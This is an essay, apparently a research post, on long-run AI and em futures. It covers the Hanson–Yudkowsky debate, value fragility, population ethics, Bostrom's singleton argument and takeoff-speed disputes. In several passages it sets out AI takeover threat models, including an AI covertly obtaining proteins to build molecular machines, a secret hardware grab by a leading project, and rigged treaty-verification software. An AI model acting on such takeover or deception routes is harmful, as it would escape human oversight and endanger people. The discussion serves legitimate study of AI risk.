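His example is easy to accept because such an em would lose much less by dying than we would, and a person with ordinary human values might come to feel the same in its place. Yudkowsky was asking about changes that no such reasoning could justify to us, and the published reply includes no example of one that Hanson would refuse. It also does not explain how something good would survive if nobody wanted it.

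### Why Yudkowsky thought value was fragile

Seven weeks later, Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals reliably inherited from human morality. He included in human morality both people's present morals and the standards they use to revise them.

He would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand. But he claimed that such a place would not arise by default, because good things appear when somebody values them and acts to create them.

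Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one part of human values and keeps nearly all the rest. A mind that lacked boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted only the right feelings might always feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought that losing any one of these values would be enough to ruin the future.

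An obvious reply is that values will survive if they are useful. Boredom, for instance, makes people try new things. Yudkowsky answered that an efficient agent needs to explore only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and can then repeat the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because they happened to evolve that way.

Fragile values need not be exclusively human. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would list first. In his view, losing any of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but if an alien species had evolved just those three, "we might even want to be friends".

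In a comment on *Value is Fragile*, Hanson said he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to have produced humanlike values. Yudkowsky replied that the path of evolution looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us.

The argument is most convincing for a single powerful AI that pursues a badly chosen goal unchecked. Ems would start with human values, and competition would have to remove those values. Curiosity might survive for a long time, since firms that never tried anything new would lose to firms that did. But Hanson expected that our distant descendants would already know nearly everything worth knowing. Exploration would then bring very little benefit, and agents who still loved novelty would spend resources that their rivals saved.

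### A trillion lives or ten billion

People who agree about how ems would live could still disagree about whether a huge number of modest lives is better than a small number of excellent ones. This question belongs to population ethics. Two of its simplest theories are the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and the average view, which divides that total by the number of people.

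In the table, a life with a welfare of zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| World | Welfare per life | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion barely good lives | 1 | 1 trillion | 1 |
| Ten billion very good lives | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A trillion slightly bad lives | −1 | −1 trillion | −1 |

The world with the trillion barely good lives is better on the total view, but much worse on the average view, than the world with the ten billion very good ones. Because the first world has a hundred times as many people, the second would be better on the total view only if a very good life were worth more than a hundred barely good ones.

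Many people find the total view's preference absurd, and the philosopher Derek Parfit called it the "repugnant conclusion". The average view also has an odd consequence, which is that adding a happy person to a world can make that world worse because everyone else is happier. *No human life was not a misery until the 1950s* rejects this way of thinking and argues that a life worth living has the same value whatever else is going on, because the experiences in it are the same.

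Hanson's remarks lean towards the total view. He wrote that people who reject the em era might be rejecting one with "far more creatures who consider their lives worth living". In the reading group, he told a reader who hoped for universal abundance that it would require strict limits on population. He argued that such limits would mean plenty for people who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not exist yet. He thus treated never being created as a kind of deprivation. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody would reply that a person who never exists cannot be poor.

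The total view is a risky basis for defending ems, because a small difference in their welfare can reverse the verdict. If the estimate for each em were two points too high, the trillion lives would be slightly bad instead of barely good, and the best world in the table would become the worst. The same error about the ten billion would lower their total only from 800 billion to 780 billion. So if the total view is correct, the verdict on ems depends almost entirely on Hanson's claim that poor ems would be happy.

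Even if the claim is true, a crowded em world might waste much of its potential. Suppose 1 trillion ems each have a welfare of 1, and that running half as many on the same hardware would give each one enough extra resources and leisure to raise its welfare to 3. Total welfare would rise from 1 trillion to 1.5 trillion. But competition would push the population above 500 billion, because making more copies would still be profitable.

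Bostrom's complaint about lost opportunity depends on population ethics too. In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson expected some people alive today to survive as "ancients" on the margins of far future worlds. Their tiny fraction of future income would be plenty to live on. Bostrom considered an outcome much like this a disaster, because eudaemonic agents would get so little of what they could have had.

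Suppose the ten billion very good lives use 1 per cent of the available resources, and competitors whose existence has no value use the rest. If eudaemonic agents had all the resources, they could support a trillion such lives, and total welfare would be 80 trillion instead of 800 billion. On the total view, 99 per cent of the possible value is lost, although nobody is worse off than before. On the average view, nothing is lost, because average welfare is 80 either way. The total view therefore supports both Bostrom's complaint and Hanson's hope for a vast population of ems. They disagree mainly about what to compare the future with, since Hanson asks whether its inhabitants would be glad to exist and Bostrom asks how much better it could have been.

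### If nobody is conscious

Hanson's defences do not apply to the future in which consciousness disappears. He advises people to see a new era from the point of view of its typical residents, but unconscious machines have no point of view, and they do not enjoy anything, feel proud or consider life worth living. The precedent of foragers and farmers does not help either, because farmers were conscious, however much foragers disliked their way of life.

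A larger population does not help either, because a trillion systems with no welfare still have a total welfare of zero. On the average view, there are no lives to average. The LessWrong defence of poor people's lives also fails here, because it bases their value on feelings such as joy and contentment. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether a mind could make discoveries without being conscious, but he thought a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

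Someone who thinks knowledge or beauty matters even if nobody experiences it could still find value in such a world. On the total view, an empty economy would be better than a trillion slightly bad lives, so a person who expected ems to suffer might prefer it to an em world. An empty economy could still be an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently replace a future that might have contained a great many good lives.

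Hanson's doubts about thoughtless workers concern only how likely this future is. In defending the em era, he also assumes that ems are conscious. If biological naturalism is right, his trillion ems would have zero welfare too, even if they claimed to be happy.

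## Could anything short of a singleton prevent them?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that if unguided competition leads to joyless or unconscious economies, only a singleton can prevent them. He did not claim to know whether it does, and he saw no strong reason to assume either answer.

Bostrom began by rejecting two excuses for doing nothing. The first was that the winners of a competition are fitter and so deserve the world's resources. He answered that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call their victory a good thing. The second was that the outcome is regrettable but the theory of evolution makes it unavoidable. He replied that no fundamental principle stops people from intervening in their own evolution. They could try to keep dangerous competitors from arising or change the conditions under which those competitors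 win.

### Keeping dangerous competitors from arising

Exact copying would not keep out dangerous competitors, because new kinds of mind could still arise in other ways and some people alive today would already put multiplying ahead of leisure. Prevention would require these people to disappear from the population, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He thought prevention could play a supporting role at most, for instance through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

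In a footnote he suggested a "safety pact" for people who want to keep their values. An em who planned to alter her mind could first make a copy and authorise it to reverse the changes within a set time if it judged them to be for the worse. This might protect her from changing her values by accident, but it wouldn't stop people who don't mind their values changing.

### Changing what pays

That left the second option, which Bostrom called modifying the fitness function. A fitness function describes how an agent's traits affect the number of copies or descendants it leaves. Laws and customs already shape this function. Bostrom rejected the complaint that modifying it would help the weak at the expense of the strong, because a society's rules partly determine who counts as strong.

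The crudest policy would be to ban outsourcing and other ways of life that threaten eudaemonic agents. Bostrom thought a ban would be expensive, because outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. People would still outsource the tasks where it saved most, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

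In the earlier example, two clans start with equal fortunes. One spends a tenth of its earnings on art, so its fortune grows by 9 per cent a year while the other's grows by 10, and its share of the total shrinks. If the government took a tenth of the earnings of any clan that spent nothing on pursuits like art, both fortunes would grow by 9 per cent a year and the shares would stay equal.

Bostrom did not want to tax every non-eudaemonic agent out of existence, because many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to us. He cared most about the total resources that eudaemonic agents held, so even unconscious robots that owned property could be welcome. If robots made the economy a hundred times larger and kept nine-tenths of it, eudaemonic agents would have a much smaller share than before but ten times the wealth.

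### Why not leave it to the market?

Governments today see no special need to tax investment to get people to spend more on enjoying themselves. Anyone who values music can pay for it. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough because of theft, changing values and free riding, the same reasons he gave against relying on property rights.

Each side could steal from the other, but he expected the more productive side to gain on balance. And if a few eudaemonic agents in each generation lost interest in worthwhile pursuits, at least as many others would have to acquire that interest to make up for it.

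Even if people's values never changed, free riding could stop them from protecting what they value. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $100 to ensure that eudaemonic agents exist in the distant future, and that a $50 million fund could achieve this. A compulsory payment of $50 each would leave all of them better off. But each person's $50 is only a millionth of the cost, so if payment is voluntary, everyone has a reason to keep the money and the fund never starts.

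Ordinary governments already punish theft and collect taxes for public goods. These three problems justify some kind of government, but not yet a single authority for the whole world.

### Why a local power would lose

The case for a singleton depends on what happens between governments. Suppose the two clans are countries. One taxes drudgery and spends the proceeds on art, so it grows by 9 per cent a year, while its neighbour grows by 10. As with the clans, the artistic country's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 29 per cent in a century. The policy stops selection inside the country, but selection would, in Bostrom's words, "simply reemerge at a higher level". The country would eventually become marginal, die out or give up its policy. If an em economy grew as much in a month as these countries do in a year, the same decline would take a little over eight years.

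A singleton avoids this problem because it has no outside rivals. Bostrom allowed that a local power could avoid it too, only if its policy also made the country as productive as possible. But the country would have adopted such a policy for profit anyway.

The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is the inference that a country that falls behind will lose. In this example, the artistic country still gets richer every year. It has to abandon its policy only if its richer neighbour can use that wealth to conquer it or to buy up something both countries need. The argument is therefore strongest where attack is easy or where valuable territory still has no owner, as in space.

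Settling space would also be difficult for a singleton, which would have to enforce its laws across enormous distances for millions of years. Bostrom considered this a technical problem. A singleton could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws, and require them to pass that desire on to their offspring with ever stricter checks. Until it knew how to do this reliably, it could postpone settling space.

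### The detour through war

Some eudaemonic agents might still survive a general war for resources by joining a winning coalition whose members could not betray them. Bostrom called this a detour because the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. It would have no outside rivals, and to remain stable it would have to control its own evolution, perhaps by taxing eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents differently and banning the most dangerous types. Bostrom thought it better to build the singleton directly, since the war would waste lives and resources and a doomsday weapon could kill everyone.

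His definition of a singleton is broad. If a permanent alliance or a shared moral code counts as one, then "only a singleton can control evolution" is a much weaker claim than "only a world government can".

### Hanson on total tech wars

The 2008 debate turned to this question in late November. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that develops em researchers one day before anyone else. He suggested that if advanced nanotechnology already existed, the ems might speed themselves up to 100,000 times the human pace in an hour and a million times in two hours. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. He thought a state with a lead in loyal ems could disarm the world's dictatorships.

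Hanson answered on 29 November with "Total Tech Wars", which appears in his volume with Yudkowsky. People in a total war believe that the enemy will accept only total victory, that they cannot surrender, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. They may conclude that they must never cooperate with the enemy or tolerate much dissent or luxury at home. They need not start shooting, because the best strategy may be to grow quietly and strike at the end. Any new technology can look like a battle in such a war, since some people gain more from it than others.

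Hanson's main point was that a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes it does. A simple game shows how this could happen. Two countries are developing a technology, and each must decide whether to share its work or race. The numbers below are invented payoffs for the first country, and the second faces the same choice.

| First country's choice | Second country shares | Second country races |
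|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

The two countries share and receive 10 each if they expect each other to share, but race and receive 4 each if they expect a race. A country does better by sharing only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to share. Alarming talk could push that estimate below two-thirds and start a race that neither side wanted. Hanson asked people not to cause a total war by discussing one carelessly, and not to treat other people's discussion as strong evidence that they were planning one.

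He agreed that ems would be very disruptive, and he thought the order of discoveries would matter. If scanning and brain modelling worked well before computers were cheap, ems would replace workers gradually as hardware costs fell. If the last piece of the model arrived when computers were already cheap, one group could suddenly become enormously rich. But he thought most conflict in modern societies takes place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm. He added that governments are bad at guessing which technology races they can win and tend to overestimate the benefits of being first.

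Yudkowsky disliked the term "total war" and preferred to describe a technology as "winner take all". He thought that whether a technology gives one party the option of taking over doesn't depend on what people expect. He imagined an AI with inhuman goals that gains a decisive lead and values sharing its technology at 10 units and taking over the universe at 1,000. If 1,000 replaces the 8 in the table, racing is better whatever the other side does, so trust no longer helps. Yudkowsky accepted that prophecies of war could be self-fulfilling in one of three possible technology landscapes, but he thought AI belonged to another.

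### Why Yudkowsky wanted a singleton

The next day Yudkowsky published "Singletons Rule OK", in which he called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that if many agents can attack one another, they all have to spend heavily on defence and deterrence, and that if nobody can allocate property in space, they race to burn the cosmic commons, as in Hanson's own model. Both use up resources that could have supported happy, safe people.

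He also feared what people might do in private. He imagined a serial killer's digital descendant who keeps a septillion minds captive on a computer powered by a star and defends it against all rescuers. A future that reliably prohibits slavery needs some way to stop agents from using their computers for it. This argument does not depend on selection, because one rich sadist beyond the reach of any law could do immense harm even if cruelty brought no competitive advantage.

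Yudkowsky thought any satisfactory future would need at least some stable properties that held everywhere, though he did not insist on a singleton by name. If AI could not improve itself fast enough to take over, his fallback was for uploads to set up a central operating system with a constitution. A majority vote, or something like it, would control the system's "root account", which has power over everything else on it. The system would prevent the uploads' descendants from burning the cosmic commons.

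Majority rule would work poorly for voters who can copy themselves, because the clan that multiplied fastest would soon have a majority. Before the first contested election, the constitution would have to limit copying or base votes on something other than headcount. The post does not resolve this problem.

Hanson said he was not assuming that a friendly AI was impossible, and he agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one. He told Yudkowsky that a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like a declaration of total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not stabbed anyone. Hanson then compared an AI project to a person who plans to step on an ant. The person may not think of this as war,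 but would be in trouble if they announced the plan and had badly underestimated the ant. Projects that promised a takeover might provoke a serious conflict for nothing if AIs could not take over easily.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their language suggested. Hanson wrote that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI. Miller suggested in the comments that Hanson was describing the period after the first ems, when no group would be likely to dominate, while Yudkowsky was describing the period after an intelligence explosion. If a long gap separated the two periods, both could be right.

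### A singleton that forms later

In chapter 11 of his 2014 book, Bostrom allowed that many powers might survive the arrival of machine intelligence and that a singleton might still form afterwards. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the chapter, says this could happen through a second technological transition, if it were large enough to give one superintelligent system a decisive strategic advantage. For example, ems might come first and then invent AI that improves itself.

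A small lead could matter more in a second transition than in the first. Suppose two projects complete the first transition three days apart. If research then runs a thousand times faster than before, three days of research equal more than eight years at the old pace, and the leader might finish the next breakthrough before its rival starts. But Bostrom noted that spying and imitation might speed up too. If they sped up as much as research, the rival could copy as much of the leader's work in those three days as it could have in eight years before.

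Another route is for organisations to grow. If copy clans and superorganisms have less internal conflict, as Shulman expected, organisations could become much larger before they were too hard to manage. Bostrom did not rule out the opposite result, since machine intelligence could also help small groups break away.

The third route is a treaty. Rival powers could save the cost of their armies and divide up space instead of racing for it. The main obstacle is cheating. Two nuclear powers may both prefer a world without nuclear weapons and still keep them, because each suspects the other would hide a few. Bostrom thought machine intelligence might make promises easier to verify and enforce.

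A singleton that forms late may not preserve the values people hold now. Assadi warns that competition could change what people want. If it had already made them workaholics, for example, a treaty among them would protect their new values rather than the ones people hold today.

### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage. Bostrom would probably count a world government as a singleton, and multilateral coordination too if it were stable and covered everyone. A strong defensive advantage is a real alternative to the singleton he proposes.

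**World government.** A government with a monopoly on force could forbid practices that are profitable but ruinous in the long run. Assadi finds mixed historical evidence about whether one will form. Political units have grown larger over a long period, which suggests that one will, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, because if it collapsed, even after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future.

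States might create a world government voluntarily, or one of them might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. That seems too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. Reaching 95 would take about six times as much relative growth. But output is only a rough guide to power. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

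Groups sometimes solve such problems through multilateral coordination, without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places, and the fishers policed the system themselves. States have also cooperated, for example to limit the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer.

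Competition between great powers is harder to restrain, partly because they cannot easily commit to how they will act in the future. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the land. But the extra land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more the following year.

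Assadi discusses several remedies. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement. They might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce its terms, if each side could trust the other's engineers. A 2015 programming contest gives a reason to doubt that they could. Contestants had to write innocent-looking software for checking nuclear warheads that would secretly let a country cheat, and the winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead. AI systems might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code, but if they resemble today's neural networks, their code may be almost as hard to read as a brain. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

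A defensive advantage could help, because a society that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is inefficient. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the major continents, but foragers on the remotest islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders, could keep their way of life until ships could reach them. The expansion of the universe might eventually offer similar protection, because it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Societies would compete for a very long time before then, so an advantage that protected single planets or stars would help much more.

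The direct answer to Bostrom's argument about local powers is that a country might be able to defend itself. The artistic country could ignore its faster-growing neighbour if no amount of wealth could buy a successful invasion. But it would still lose a share of any unclaimed territory by focusing on art, so it might have to race for land first and turn to art later.

### A lower bound

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation:

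P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their product is 0.245, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least about one in four. If someone thought the three conditions equally likely, they would have to give each one nearly an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had failed, to get the bound below 1 per cent.

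Each later probability must take the earlier failures into account. If states never form a world government, whatever prevented it might also make a strong treaty less likely, so estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would be a mistake. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and that no uncontrolled AI seizes power first. A 20 per cent chance that either assumption fails would lower the bound from 0.245 to 0.196.

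The result is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. But this holds only if an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are absent. Assadi states this premise and finds it hard to see what else could prevent such a future. However, competition might happen to reward what people would have chosen anyway, or technology might keep changing too fast for selection to have much effect. If an evolutionary future followed only half the time when the conditions were absent, the lower bound would be only about 12 per cent.

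Assadi defines an evolutionary future neutrally, so the number also doesn't measure how bad the future would be. The probability of a catastrophe would be lower if some unchosen futures turned out well. Even so, the calculation makes the possibility hard to dismiss without great confidence in at least one of the three conditions.

### When the cure is dangerous

Bostrom ended his 2004 paper by separating the long-run need for a singleton from the question of what to support now. He admitted that a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. In his note on singletons, he added that creating one by force while rivals still had significant power could be dangerous, though in some situations trying to stop one could also be dangerous. A good singleton might guard against its own mistakes by keeping a variety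 of societies within it.

Assadi quotes Caplan on why global tyranty might last. Without an outside world, the rulers would see no evidence that a better way of life was possible, and they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Avoiding all change is also easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. This reverses Bostrom's main argument for a singleton, because having no rivals would let it protect music but would also let it survive even if it were cruel and incompetent.

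Assadi also doubts that people can do much about value erosion. The more competition controls history, the more reason there is to worry about it, but the less reason to think that anyone's decisions now will prevent it. He suggests that working toward multilateral coordination may be more promising than working toward a world government.

If the singleton is an AI, its makers also have to get its goals right. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that a singleton leaves only one chance to do this. *The Polarity Problem* develops the point with a thought experiment in which each superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it acts as humanity's advocate. A single ruling AI would then be safe only one time in ten. With many such AIs, about a tenth would be aligned, which might be enough for humanity to survive.

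How much it helps to have many AIs depends on how many aligned ones humanity needs. Suppose each of 100 AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least 5 are aligned is about 98 per cent, but the chance that at least 20 are is only about 0.2 per cent. So 100 AIs would be far safer than one if humanity needed 5 aligned AIs, but far more dangerous if it needed 20. The chances might not be independent, because companies that use similar training methods could all make the same mistake. Even aligned AIs would have to keep up with competitors that devoted no resources to human welfare.

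## Why did sudden-takeover stories dominate?

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson had been writing about em wages for twenty years and Bostrom about value erosion for more than ten. Their colleagues cited this work and argued about it, yet most of what the field published concerned a single AI that suddenly takes over.

### How much attention did the slow scenarios get?

*Superintelligence* makes the imbalance easy to measure. In a later edition, its fifteen chapters fill 320 pages.

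| Chapters | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Past progress and routes to superintelligence | 74 |
| 4–8 | Takeoff speed, takeover by one power, and a superintelligence's likely goals | 80 |
| 9, 10, 12 and 13 | Controlling a superintelligence and choosing its goals | 93 |
| 11 | Multipolar outcomes | 32 |
| 14–15 | Strategy | 41 |

Nearly a third of chapter 11 is about how a singleton might still form, which leaves about 22 pages for worlds that stay multipolar. The passage that ends with a "Disneyland without children" takes up about two of those pages.

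The 2008 debate had a similar balance. It fills just over 400 pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, and the five posts devoted to ems take up 43 of them.

Other prominent texts covered the subject in less depth. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers worlds with many AIs. But he mainly asks whether the well-designed ones could keep the others in check, which is a different problem from competition wearing down everyone's values. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in his article *The Singularity*, warns that financial, intellectual or military competition may lead developers to ignore safety constraints, but then largely sets the practical problem aside. He cites Hanson's 1994 article on uploads in a footnote about the social and political role of emulations.

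The surveys were also mostly about the design of powerful AI systems. One was Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013) is broader and covers measures society could take, external constraints on AI, and safer internal designs.

Reviewers could overlook the slow scenarios. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) goes through most of Bostrom's book but does not mention the multipolar chapter. Its closest remark is that the book would be useful even if no single superintelligence came to dominate.

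In *Superintelligence 17*, Grace wrote that the small space given to multipolar scenarios probably did not reflect a wider consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important, and named Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite view. A vote at the 2011 debate at Jane Street Capital supports her. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

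An audience at a trading firm split almost evenly after hearing both cases, which suggests that slow, multipolar scenarios lacked attention more than they lacked support. However, that audience may not represent the field, and Hanson admitted that contrarians usually win such debates.

### Why Yudkowsky expected steep jumps

Many AI risk writers expected AI to improve too quickly for anyone to compete with it. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes an AI that works out how proteins fold, gets laboratories to send it custom-made proteins by courier, and uses them to build its first molecular machines about a week later. If it thought a million times faster than a person, it would do more than 19,000 years of human thinking in that week.

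In the debate he described several ways that steady effort can produce a sudden jump. One improvement may make another possible, as he thought had happened when human ancestors pulled ahead of chimpanzees. An insight such as calculus can make many problems easier to solve. And a process may feed its output back into itself, which he illustrated with the first nuclear reactor.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the nuclear chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. He argued that a tiny change in how much each improvement contributes to the next could determine whether a project stalls or grows explosively. Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite until each splitting atom caused, on average, 1.0006 others to split. The reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes, so in the 28 minutes Fermi let it run, it doubled 14 times and grew about 16,000-fold.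 At an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky did not expect AI to grow as smoothly as this, since a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

He then distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

- **Smooth:** Nobody can take everything, even if competitors keep their discoveries to themselves.
- **Fairly steep:** A competitor who does not share pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates. If everyone shares, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate.
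- **Cliffs:** Even competitors who share everything up to some date cannot prevent the next discovery from giving one of them the option of taking over.

Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology in the fairly steep landscape and AI among the cliffs. His comparison between 10 units of value from trading and 1,000 from taking over the universe depends on this judgement, because an AI can choose the 1,000 only if the landscape makes a takeover possible.

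Yudkowsky seemed to think that gradual AI progress hardly needed his attention. When Hanson described ems arriving as a profitable new technology, Yudkowsky replied that any "sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and concluded that the vast majority of such transitions might not require anyone to worry about friendly AI. In this exchange, at least, neither man treated a slow transition as a possible disaster. Yudkowsky did call a future without a singleton abhorrent soon afterwards, but he was writing about what people should aim for, and he had already argued that AI would probably not develop slowly.

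### Hanson's objection to the speed

On 30 November 2008, Hanson published "Stuck In Throat", which summarized Yudkowsky's position and identified the parts Hanson could not accept, above all the growth rate. He took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might double its abilities in something like an hour. The economy doubles in about 15 years, so this would be an acceleration of roughly 130,000-fold, hundreds of times larger than the jumps Hanson had estimated for farming and industry.

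The rate mattered to him relative to the lead that one team usually has over the next and the time that outsiders need to react. He also doubted that one measure of "smarts" could capture most of what different AIs can do. He asked whether an AI's creators could slow its growth near human level to see what it wanted, or whether fast ems could manage it.

Hanson offered a different explanation for the cases Yudkowsky found most impressive. He argued that humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes cannot cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy what made human brains better. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest, and the inventors of farming and industry gained much smaller leads. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the others.

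Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs did trade improvements, a human could not simply install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. This is a good reply to anyone who expects humans to keep up, but it does not show that one AI would beat the rest. If a group of AIs shared all their improvements with each other, and humans could use none of them, humans would fall behind but the world would still be multipolar. Hanson pressed him on this gap, asking why an unfriendly AI would use its discoveries for war instead of trade.

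The argument about speed continued after the book appeared. Brundage quotes Hanson's 2014 objection that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". He also cites Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds it up, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought machines might hit a wall of complexity. David Thorstad recalls an expert panel that objected particularly to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Because these critics were all arguing about whether AI would take off suddenly, anyone following the debate on either side would have heard a lot about takeoff and little about em wages.

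### Preparing for the worse case

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave a reason to concentrate on sudden takeover even without being certain it would happen. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable outcome, but he wanted a strategy that would not leave people worse off if those jumps did not occur.

A plan designed for slow-growing AIs might rely on regulators learning from early mistakes. If one AI then shot ahead, the plan would fail completely, because regulators would have no chance to correct their first mistake. Someone who prepares for a sudden jump has to make the first powerful AI safe. If no jump comes, little is lost, because the same technical knowledge can help make the majority of AIs safe. Yudkowsky had already reasoned along these lines in a draft of the same chapter (Yudkowsky 2006), two years before he debated Hanson.

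Yudkowsky assumed that preparing for the harder case, a sudden takeover, would also cover the easier, slow one. This argument is sound if the danger in a slow world is that AIs will have bad goals, but it is much weaker if the danger comes from competition. Suppose researchers learn to give an AI exactly the goals they choose. An employer could then choose an AI that cares only about work, and its rivals would have the same reason as before to do likewise. Yudkowsky's approach would cover accidents but not value erosion, because safe design doesn't change which goals are profitable for competitors to choose.

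### Would a multipolar period last?

People who took em economies seriously often thought they would soon be over. Shulman made the most detailed argument for this in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", one of his guest posts in the 2008 debate. Once an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the first project to reach that point can put ems to work on improving ems. It no longer needs to find scarce experts, only computers. He described the process with three quantities:

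growth of s = h × e

Here s is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the software, h is the project's hardware, and e is the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. As s rises, the software improves and e rises.

If e grows in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and more hardware shortens the interval. A project that doubled its knowledge every year would instead double it in 37 days with ten times the hardware, and in under nine hours with a thousand times. Progress falls behind this steady doubling if e grows more slowly than s, and explodes if e grows faster. Shulman thought that steady doubling at any ordinary pace would require a very precise relationship between the software and the hardware, and that a leading project would try to get enough computers to push progress towards an explosion.

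He suggested several ways to get them. A government could hand over its server farms. A private firm could have its ems write music, books and computer games, sell these online without saying who made them, and spend the proceeds on more hardware. The firm might also approach a few dozen billionaires in secret.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that a profitable product makes a firm rich, but wealth does not make it better than other rich firms at finding the next improvement. If the firm uses its own ems for research, it gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers wholesale while everybody else paid retail. Miller was closer to Hanson, arguing that a rival with worse ems could still borrow whatever it needed if investors expected it to profit in the long run.

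Shulman accepted Miller's point, provided lenders could trust that they would be repaid and that the state would not seize the firm. He also thought a leader would be reluctant to sell ems, because buyers might copy the design and destroy the leader's monopoly. His case therefore depends heavily on secrecy. If the design leaked early, several projects could buy hardware and follow the same equation at the same time, which might produce a very fast takeoff with no single winner.

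Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, likewise called emulation "not a stable state". She argued that if human researchers can design AI, copied researchers can design it faster, and that a single clan of copies might also take over by economic means or by hacking. Salamon named four outcomes that would last: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, and human extinction. She did not include a lasting competitive world, though she said that values can be lost if competition continues for a while, and recommended Bostrom's 2004 paper on the subject.

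Miller expected a longer interval. In "Billion Dollar Bots", another guest post, he imagined a group with $300 million building an em as soon as that sum was enough. By renting off-peak computing power instead of buying a computer, the group might get a thousand hours on $3 billion worth of hardware. The first em might think at a tenth of human speed. Years would then pass before ems were cheap enough to dominate the economy. Miller had this gap in mind when he suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different periods.

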